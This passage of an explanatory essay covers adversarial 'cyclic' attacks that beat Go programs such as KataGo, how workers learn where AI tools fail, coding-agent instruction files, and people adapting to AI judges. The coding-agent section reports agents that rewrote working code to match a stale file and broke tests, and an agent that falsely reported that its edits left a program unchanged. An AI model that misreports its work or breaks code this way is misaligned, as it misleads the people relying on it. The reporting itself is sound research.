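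Finding the trick took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the trick stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. A hand-written rule against passing too early also blocked it completely. Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a new attacker, which found a far more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second attacker wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. Training it took about 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A version trained with less than 8% of KataGo's computing power already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

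Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo becomes stronger than the best human players at around 128 visits per move. The attacker used 600 visits in all the games below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

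One game that Wang and colleagues analysed, against KataGo at 1,600 visits, went like this:

1. The attacker opens with odd, weak moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human player would also expect to win from there.
2. On move 20 the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere the attacker stays close to the edges, so KataGo takes over the centre.
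3. From move 74 the attacker begins to build a wall around the stones that have enclosed its small group. Over the next hundred moves or so, it leads those stones to link up into a ring, with the small group inside and the wall outside. KataGo often plays elsewhere, possibly because it is already strong in this area.
4. On move 189 the attacker closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.
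5. The ring can no longer escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to make up the loss.

Throughout most of such a game KataGo's win estimate stays above 99%. It then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

An attacker who gets KataGo to form a ring can still lose. Wang and colleagues looked at ten games that the attacker lost, and KataGo had formed a ring or something very close to one in all of them. In four games the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six KataGo broke through the attacker's wall, though mostly with moves that would have made sense even if it had not detected the danger.

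### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

The late collapse of KataGo's win estimate looks like the horizon effect in chess, and search depth plays a part. Against KataGo at 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the attacker typically set its trap about six moves before the capture. The final version, playing against KataGo at ten million visits, set it about eight moves before the capture, which made the capture harder for KataGo's search to reach.

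But search depth cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even when KataGo searched a billion positions from each, it chose a losing move every time. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search rarely explores moves that defend it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that this mistake comes from how the network counts liberties. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a large group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from its right-hand neighbour, add one liberty of its own and pass four to the left. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree.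 In a ring, though, the totals can travel all the way round and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer to the network than it is.

A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so self-play did little to train the network in the correct method. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

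The best evidence that KataGo has a problem with rings in particular comes from changing a single stone. Wu found positions that KataGo misjudged badly, and so did Wang and colleagues. In both cases, KataGo's evaluation changed sharply when they broke the ring but left everything else that mattered the same. One critic objected that KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since the program fails only when there is a large ring.

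The role of the convolutional network is less certain. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals. An attacker retrained against it still used a cyclic attack to win 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning. The transformer program gave White an 80% chance of winning, but after they swapped one stone to break the ring of stones, it gave White 2%.

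So the mistake does not require a convolutional network. The rarity of rings in self-play is still a good explanation, because it applies to both kinds of program. Wang and colleagues found a few internal signals in KataGo that respond strongly to rings, but they did not work out how KataGo calculates those signals.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, a member of Wang's team, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times report *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. He studied records of the attacker's games and then used the attack himself, without computer help during his games.

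His version has the same structure. He builds an inner group, lures the program into surrounding it, then surrounds the program's ring and makes its capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group ready by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. The program resigned around move 210.

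In his main test, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then beat the same program after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before the first move. A professional who received nine stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

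Tseng and colleagues later had him try attacks on programs that were harder to beat, including KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, which had trained on examples of the cyclic attack for about a year.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, an older program | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won |
| KataGo, end of 2023, "gift" trick | 1 | Won |
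| KataGo, end of 2023, "gift" trick | 256 and 512 | Lost every attempt |
| KataGo, end of 2023, intricate cyclic attack | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, end of 2023, cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | Won |

The gift trick uses a rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it needs to capture one back, but that capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. A group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead then survives.

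Pelrine could easily set this up against a program that barely searched. When KataGo searched more, he had to make the gift attractive enough for it to play, but not so attractive that it examined the next few moves and found the trap. A trained attacker managed this and won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but all of Pelrine's attempts at that level failed.

In a cyclic attack, the player can put more moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, so that a deeper search still misses the danger. This intricate version was difficult to play, however, because Pelrine had to link several unusual shapes. He succeeded only when his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which Tseng and colleagues suspect made KataGo less likely to examine the threat.

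The bigger ring was much simpler. Pelrine mainly had to keep the inner group small enough that KataGo couldn't invade it and the ring didn't connect to KataGo's other stones. The transformer program was the easiest of these opponents to beat.

One win after more than 20 attempts shows that the weakness was still there, but a player who needed to win a particular game could not have relied on it. The win on the third attempt suggests a more serious weakness in KataGo, because the method was simpler and KataGo was using eight times as much search. KataGo has continued to train since then, so neither result shows how Pelrine would do against a current network.

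### What the attack costs the player

Kasparov had a fair chance of beating Deep Blue with his normal chess, so he had something to lose by changing his style. Pelrine had almost no chance of beating KataGo with normal Go, so trying the cyclic attack put very little chance of winning at risk. A failed attack can give away nearly the whole board, but a loss by 100 points counts the same as a loss by one.

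The same moves would put a player at a disadvantage against a person, because they give up a large early lead to set a trap that most players would avoid. The trained attacker has no ordinary skill to fall back on, so it does badly against people. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

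Pelrine can still play normally against people, so his main burden was preparation. The research team spared him the largest part of it by paying for the training run, in which the attacker played about a million games. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

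Pelrine still had to study the attacker's games and work out a method that a person could follow. He told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and that an intermediate player could use it. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several strong programs. But the reported wins come from Pelrine and enthusiasts who chose to share their successes, so they don't show how often an average club player would succeed.

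The attack also takes close attention during the game. The player has to keep the inner group the right size and the outer wall strong, without falling too far behind elsewhere. Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005 came because he fell too far behind on the rest of the board.

Practising cyclic attacks mostly teaches a player how to beat Go programs and is of little use against people. Wu notes that a large ring in real danger comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and that it makes news when it does. Arimaa players who practised taking Bomb's camel hostage, by contrast, were also learning a good general strategy.

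Even that knowledge can go out of date. Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against a newer KataGo that had been trained to defend rings. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 visits but, like the poker strategies tuned to a single opponent, it got worse against the old version, where its win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

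The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that Go programs should no longer be called superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. The original title described Go as "un-solved". The author changed it after readers pointed out that solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go, but kept the main argument.

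Readers also disagreed about who deserved credit for the victory. A computer had found the strategy, using a lot of processing power, and Pelrine had learned it from the computer's games. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* leaned towards crediting the computer, joking that people don't stand a chance against the machine by themselves.

The essay argues in reply that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Nobody can memorise a reply to every move, so a player has to learn a general idea and apply it in new positions, just as people do when they learn from a human coach. This seems right for Pelrine, who had no help during play and had to adjust the attack to each game, but it would not apply to someone who received moves from a computer during the game.

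Another reader suggested that the problem might be limited to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after seeing evidence from other programs. Wu had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. People had also beaten the Chinese program Fine Art with the attack.

Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation behind the attacks, now prefers the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*, 2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

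The first half of Wu's description is hard to dispute. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Pelrine, a much weaker player, beat a version of the same program while giving it a nine-stone handicap, which shows how little his wins depended on general strength at Go.

The second half is harder to test, because nobody can measure a human champion's worst case in the same way. A researcher would have to train a program on a million games against Lee Sedol while his play stayed the same. The essay suggests that only another top grandmaster could exploit a flaw in the play of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, but that is a guess. KataGo fails the more practical standard that Tseng and colleagues use, because an opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would not.

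KataGo also doesn't learn during a match. A strong human player who lost a ring this way would watch for it in the next game. JBXKata005 lost a ring in all 15 of its even games against Pelrine.

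## Work: choosing, splitting and rewriting tasks around what the model does badly

Pelrine won by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged. People who use AI at work usually want to avoid the model's weaknesses, because its mistakes waste their time or money. They keep some tasks away from the model, split others with it, change its inputs and check its output. Researchers call such a change in behaviour a workaround when it lets people keep using a tool despite a known limit.

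These methods depend on knowing the model's error boundary, the line between the tasks it does well and those it does badly. No one tells new users where that line is, so most learn it by making mistakes.

### Learning where the model fails

The idea goes back to experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which online workers played a game of deciding whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

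With these payoffs, it makes sense for a worker to accept only if they are more than 80% sure that Marvin is right. The rock-paper-scissors player who always chose paper needed to be just as sure that his opponent still favoured rock.

On average, workers moved closer to the best possible choices as they played. In one worker's game, the AI, Marvin, failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After more losses she distrusted it on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter.

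Her early rule was too narrow, while a worker who distrusts Marvin on all small shapes has a rule that is too broad. Each needless press of the button gives up 4 cents and each wrongly accepted answer loses 16, so here the broad rule loses less money unless it causes more than four needless presses for every error the narrow rule lets through.

Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two. Scores generally fell as the objects gained visible features. Bansal and colleagues also report that people learned better when Marvin always failed on one side of the boundary and never on the other.

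These results may overstate people's ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried and failed. The game also gave feedback after every decision, whereas an office worker may not find out that a figure was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

Generative AI's failures are less predictable, because it can fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this. Each of 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on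 further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price if it was no higher than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a small gap that could be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more by making the tool look unpredictable.

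People seem to have adjusted only weakly to what they saw. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20. Participants had to write their own prompts, which may explain why they bid so little even after one error, but doesn't easily explain why bids fell so little.

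People can also lower their average bid without learning which tasks the tool does badly. Someone who uses it a little less for everything loses some of its good work and still accepts some of its bad work.

### Dividing cases between a doctor and a model

Bansal and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital to explain how a person can split decisions with a model. The model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and a doctor uses the prediction to decide who should enter a costly outpatient programme. If the model is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, the doctor should decide for the first group herself and follow the model for the rest.

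How much time she spends and how many errors she accepts depend on how precisely she knows where the model fails. Suppose 30 of her 100 patients are young, and 10 of those have low blood pressure. If she knows that the model fails only on young patients with low blood pressure, she decides those 10 cases herself. If she has noticed only that it does badly with young patients, she decides all 30 and, at 15 minutes each, spends five hours on the 20 it would have got right. If she has noticed the problem only in young women, she saves time but accepts wrong predictions about young men.

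The boundary would be harder to learn in a real hospital than in the game, because the doctor and the model may have different information. She may know that a patient doesn't take his medicine, even though his records don't mention it, and the model may use trends in test results that she doesn't follow. The model can then be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her, so its errors seem random.

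She also gets poor feedback. She has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back. If a patient in the programme stays well, she can't tell whether the model was wrong to predict a return or the programme prevented one. Once she stops using the model for a group of patients, its usage records contain less evidence about how it handles them.

### Reshaping the input

Sometimes people can change the situation so that the model can still do the task. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a strategy game alongside an AI with deliberately built-in failures. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could keep the AI attacking by using their own units to draw enemies out of that quarter. The paper suggests that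 a simpler, less capable AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one that people can't predict.

In office work, people often work around a model's weaknesses by changing the data they give it. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project meant to let non-technical staff ask questions about a staff development fund in ordinary language. The plan was to have Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, read the fund's transaction log. But the log was likely to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too much for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

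A staff member solved this by splitting the task. They wrote a script to combine, count and summarise the raw data, then had Copilot answer questions about the resulting reports. A bigger context window might not have been enough, because models in research cited by Lee and colleagues made poorer use of information in the middle of a long input.

The script took time to write and created other problems. If the reports give only yearly totals, for example, Copilot can't pick out a single odd payment. The project was also meant to make non-technical staff more independent, but they now needed someone who could maintain a script. The result was what Lee and colleagues call a shadow system, which does some of the work of official systems but is outside the organisation's normal oversight.

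The staff member found the politics harder than the programming. Colleagues worried about their jobs. A manager publicly questioned the staff member's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project should cost nothing and go through central approval. Progress once stopped for months until a senior academic stepped in. Lee and colleagues call this effort "invisible labour" because an organisation is unlikely to include it when counting the cost of its AI tools.

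All of this comes from one person's account of their own project, based on field notes, memory and old emails. The manager might describe the same events as reasonable caution about an unofficial system that handled staff data. Any new software might have met the same resistance, so the model's limits may not have caused it. The paper gives no figures for the hours the workaround took, the hours it saved or how often Copilot's answers were right, so readers can't tell whether the effort was worthwhile.

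### Writing instructions for coding agents

Software teams have produced better measurements. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. It may start each session with no information about the project, so teams write an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads each time. The file might give the command that runs the project's tests, describe the project's layout or set style rules. By early 2026 more than 60,000 open-source projects had one.

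Three studies ran agents on the same tasks with and without such files. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's agent Codex redo small changes from ten projects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a wider range of tasks and checked whether the resulting code passed tests. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared Codex with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The table gives their results for files that came with the projects.

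| Study | Tasks | Success with the file | Time or running cost with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 | Not measured | Median time down 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138 | Up 2.4 points on average, which could be chance | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Khatri | 15 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex | Claude Code 56% instead of 53%, Codex 57% instead of 59% | No consistent change |

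The first two results on cost are hard to reconcile because both studies used Codex with versions of GPT-5.2. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and selected files with particular kinds of content, which may have helped.

The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments did follow their instructions. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools named in the instruction files, which explains the higher cost. But descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner. Instruction files that the AI models wrote themselves raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, with no significant effect on success.

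Khatri looked at attempts that had nearly succeeded and found that the agents had chosen the wrong design or made a mistake carrying out the right one. They rarely lacked a fact that a file could have supplied. His study was small, though, and he estimated that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

One instruction does seem to have saved time. A project's instruction file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the suite about 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in nearly a quarter less time. The result comes from only five tasks, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to include only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project.

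None of the three studies measured how long people spent writing the files.

### When the instructions go out of date

Teams also have to keep the files current, and many don't. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that company teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that 42.2% of the more popular projects with instruction files kept them in more than one format, so a team with a new test command may have to make the same edit in several files.

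An outdated instruction file can lead a coding agent to break working code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Agents adding a feature followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

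Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent receiving the file as an instruction but seeing the code only as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or document can't take control of them. The fix was one sentence in the user's own settings that told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report the conflict. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

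Few adaptations take less effort than this one, but it would do harm in a project where the file is right and the code needs to change. Xu and Wu tested only projects with outdated files.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible problem in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They took three outdated lines from real projects and ran two Claude models on 22 bug-fixing tasks, with each line left alone, corrected or deleted. One line gave a test command that pointed to a folder the developers had since moved. The models fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with each version of that line, so someone who looked only at the results would not have noticed a difference.

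The work behind those results did differ. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took 5.8 steps when the command was correct and 7.8 when it was outdated or missing, so the outdated line saved no steps. The evidence is tentative, since Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear difference in effort for the smaller model or for the other two lines.

No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so each later session could run into the same problem until a person noticed it and made a one-line edit.

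### Reorganising the code itself

Teams can also restructure their code so that AI can edit it more safely. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 short programs on CodeHealth, a measure of how easily people can understand code. They then asked AI models to tidy up each program without changing what it did, and ran tests to see which programs the models had broken.

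Five medium-sized models broke well-structured programs 15 to 30% less often than other programs. The best of the five broke 19% of the well-structured programs and 28% of the rest. Claude Code, tested on 1,000 of the programs, broke 4% of the well-structured ones and 5% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. A team that uses a stronger agent may gain less from restructuring its code, although Claude Code also made more cautious changes, often just renaming things.

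Two of the authors work for CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth. The programs came from programming contests and are not much like business software. The study also compared programs that already differed, so it doesn't estimate how much work it would take to restructure messy code or how much that would help.

Restructuring code is one of the safer adaptations. Well-structured code is easier for people to work with too, so a team keeps much of the benefit if it changes its AI system.

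### Checking the output

Whatever a worker does beforehand, she still has to decide how much of the output to check. Return to the office worker who spends 20 minutes summarising each log, and who would need three hours to repair the damage from a bad answer. Suppose she could instead give the model the full log and check its answer in 10 minutes, and that an error caught this way takes only 30 minutes to fix. If f is the chance that the model fails, her average cost in minutes is:

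- 180f if she uses the full log and doesn't check
- 10 + 30f if she uses the full log and checks
- 20 if she summarises, assuming the summary always works

Checking is the best choice when the model fails on between one in fifteen and one in three logs. Below that range she should accept the answers unchecked, and above it she should summarise the logs herself. Checking also lets her measure how often the model fails.

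The result depends heavily on what share of the errors she catches. If she catches only half, checking costs 10 + 105f on average, and one of the other two options is always cheaper. She might still check occasionally to learn the failure rate, but checking routinely would waste her time.

Some checks report success without testing anything. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, the outdated test command found no tests to run, but the system reported success because of how the agents had shortened the command's output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Sonnet later ran real tests, but a person who saw only the first success message would have had false confidence in the fix.

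Users cannot always rely on an agent's own report instead of checking its work. Borg and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes reported that its edits left a program's behaviour unchanged when they had broken the program. Without Xu and Wu's extra sentence, Codex mentioned the conflict between file and code in only 2 of 80 runs, whereas Claude Code nearly always mentioned it. With the sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run. Asking an agent to report a particular kind of problem can therefore reduce the work of checking, but only for problems the user has thought of.

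### Whether this is just ordinary tool use

People adapt to every tool they use. Carpenters cut with the grain, for example, and we don't consider that a hidden drawback of saws. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that the workarounds they studied are a normal part of making AI useful and that organisations should support them openly.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) make the argument more generally in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, drawing on Tesler's law, the software design principle that every system has some complexity that designers can move but not remove. A chat window looks simple because engineers, compliance staff and other specialists handle the complexity behind it. At the bank Morgan Stanley, an AI tool gives advisers a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records within about 40 seconds, work that used to take them half an hour. The payments company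 Klarna said its customer-service bot handled 2.3 million chats in a month, as much as 700 human agents would.

If thousands of people each save half an hour, a company can afford a lot of work behind the scenes. But these figures come from the companies and the press, and they include the time saved but not the cost of the specialists who made it possible. Hasan and colleagues argue that firms' success will depend on how well they manage that hidden work.

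The comparison with ordinary tools is also limited, because a language model's wrong answer can look just like a right one, whereas a carpenter who cuts against the grain can see the torn wood. Users may therefore have to spend effort checking even the correct answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer the best available comparison of benefits and drawbacks in the same projects. They compared open-source projects whose first AI coding tool was an agent with similar projects that had not adopted one, to estimate what changed after adoption. They then separated the projects that had saved AI configuration files, such as instruction files, from those that had not.

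| Estimated change after adopting agents | No configuration files | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added per month | +48% | +69% |
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +24% | +14% |

Both groups produced more, but their code also became more complicated, so it takes longer to understand and change later. On these figures, writing configuration files looks well worth the effort, with about half the added complexity for what may be a few pages of text.

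The files may not be the reason for the better results, however. Projects that had them were more popular and more active, and their teams may have reviewed the agents' work more carefully. Some teams may have added the files only after adopting agents. The estimates are also imprecise. If the two complexity figures are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

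The controlled tests don't settle the matter, because they measured whether code passed its tests, not how simple it was. A style rule could make code simpler without helping an agent solve more tasks. Even in the projects with configuration files, complexity rose by 27%, so their teams still had to watch what the agents added.

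## Being judged by AI: changing how one speaks, writes and presents oneself

Job applicants and students usually can't stop using a faulty AI system the way an office worker can, because an employer or university chose it to judge them. A mistake can lose an applicant the job or lead to an accusation against a student, so many people change how they speak, write or describe themselves to make one less likely.

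### The standard model

Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example about school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books no longer predicts much.

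In the model, an institution announces a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on their features x, such as test scores or the wording of an application. A person can change her features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). She picks the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), the benefit of the decision minus the cost of the change. She therefore changes her features only if she would otherwise be rejected, the change gets her accepted, and it costs less than acceptance is worth to her. The institution anticipates this when it chooses the rule.

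Suppose an employer's program scores written applications out of 100 and accepts everyone who reaches 60. Ana and Ben would be equally good at the job, and both start at 50. Each extra point takes Ana four hours of work and Ben eight, because he is writing in his second language. Carl would be bad at the job and starts at 40, but he can raise his score as quickly as Ana. Each of them would spend up to 100 hours to get the job.

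| Applicant | Good at the job | Starting score | Hours to reach 60 | Hours to reach 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Ben | Yes | 50 | 80 | 160 (gives up) |
| Carl | No | 40 | 80 | 120 (gives up) |

With a threshold of 60, all three get in. If the employer raises it to 70 to keep Carl out, Ana has to do twice as much work and Ben gives up. The employer's decisions still become more accurate if more applicants are like Carl than like Ben.

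In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. They start from the rule that would be most accurate if nobody changed their behaviour to get accepted. For a broad class of costs, they prove that an institution can improve on that rule's accuracy only by raising its threshold, which also raises the burden.

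A higher threshold also widens the gap between two groups if the same change is harder for one of them, as it is for Ben. The same can happen if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 American credit scores that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed the burden of gaining each extra point and didn't measure it, so the data show which group would carry more of the burden but not how large it is.

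### When the effort is worth something

This model treats every change as gaming, but some changes make people better at what the institution cares about. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when an evaluator can encourage this kind of improvement. In its main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework score.

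Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so students study.

But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, half an hour of each would raise both scores by 2.5 points, and no weighting of the scores could make studying the better use of the hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that an evaluator can encourage a kind of effort unless people can do better on the measured features by putting the same effort into something else.

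Ben's 80 hours are not all wasted if they improve his English, because he can use it at work. But a caller who drops her dialect so that a phone system understands her has learned nothing she needs elsewhere.

People may also be wrong about the rule an AI system uses to judge them. *Strategic Classification* mostly sets this possibility aside, while *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) includes it in its model. Someone who adapts to a real weakness may get a better decision in return for the effort, but if the weakness is imagined, the same effort is wasted and may even lead to a worse decision.

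### Speaking so that a machine understands

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some dialects than with others. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues reported that five leading commercial recognisers made roughly twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a diary of their experiences over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Having to do this bothered 20 of them and made five self-conscious.

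The researchers had selected people who already believed that errors came from the way they spoke, so that 93% is not an estimate for African Americans in general. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed a broader group of 215 people from four American dialect communities. When a device misheard them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed specific changes, 71% slowed down, 73% spoke louder and 60% changed their words. Half of all participants said they stopped using the technology.

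Some of the costs were emotional. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and another said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The study had no comparison group, and most people repeat themselves when a device mishears them, so the percentages don't show how much of this effort is due to dialect. The percentages also rely on what people remember doing. An experiment described in the Acoustical Society of America's *Machine Listening* (2024) measured speech directly and found that African American English speakers changed their speed and pitch depending on whether they imagined talking to a voice assistant or to a person.

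Newer speech recognisers make far fewer errors, but they still misrecognise Black speakers more often than white speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The most accurate model got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 41.6% for an older model, so they now have much less reason to adapt. Its error rate for Black speakers was still about three times the 2.8% rate for white speakers.

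Error rates also vary between products. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports that Amazon's system got 9% of African American speakers' words wrong and 7% of white speakers', while Google's got 26% and 16%. Ordinary conversation is harder to transcribe than speech read aloud. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), five small or older systems had error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% on conversational African American English.

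A larger speech recognition model can be less accurate for some speakers. Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a higher error rate on Indian accents (19.0%) than the smallest version they tested (17.6%). The larger version often added words that nobody had said. It also turned "you should just grow sea monkeys" into "we should just go and see what happens", a fluent sentence that a reader would have no reason to doubt.

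### Guessing what an AI interviewer wants

Speakers can often see or hear that a device has misunderstood them, but job applicants rarely learn why a system rejected them, so they have to guess what it rewards. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) quotes an applicant who thought AI interviews were "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". Nine of the people interviewed for that study and 41 Reddit users described using certain keywords on purpose.

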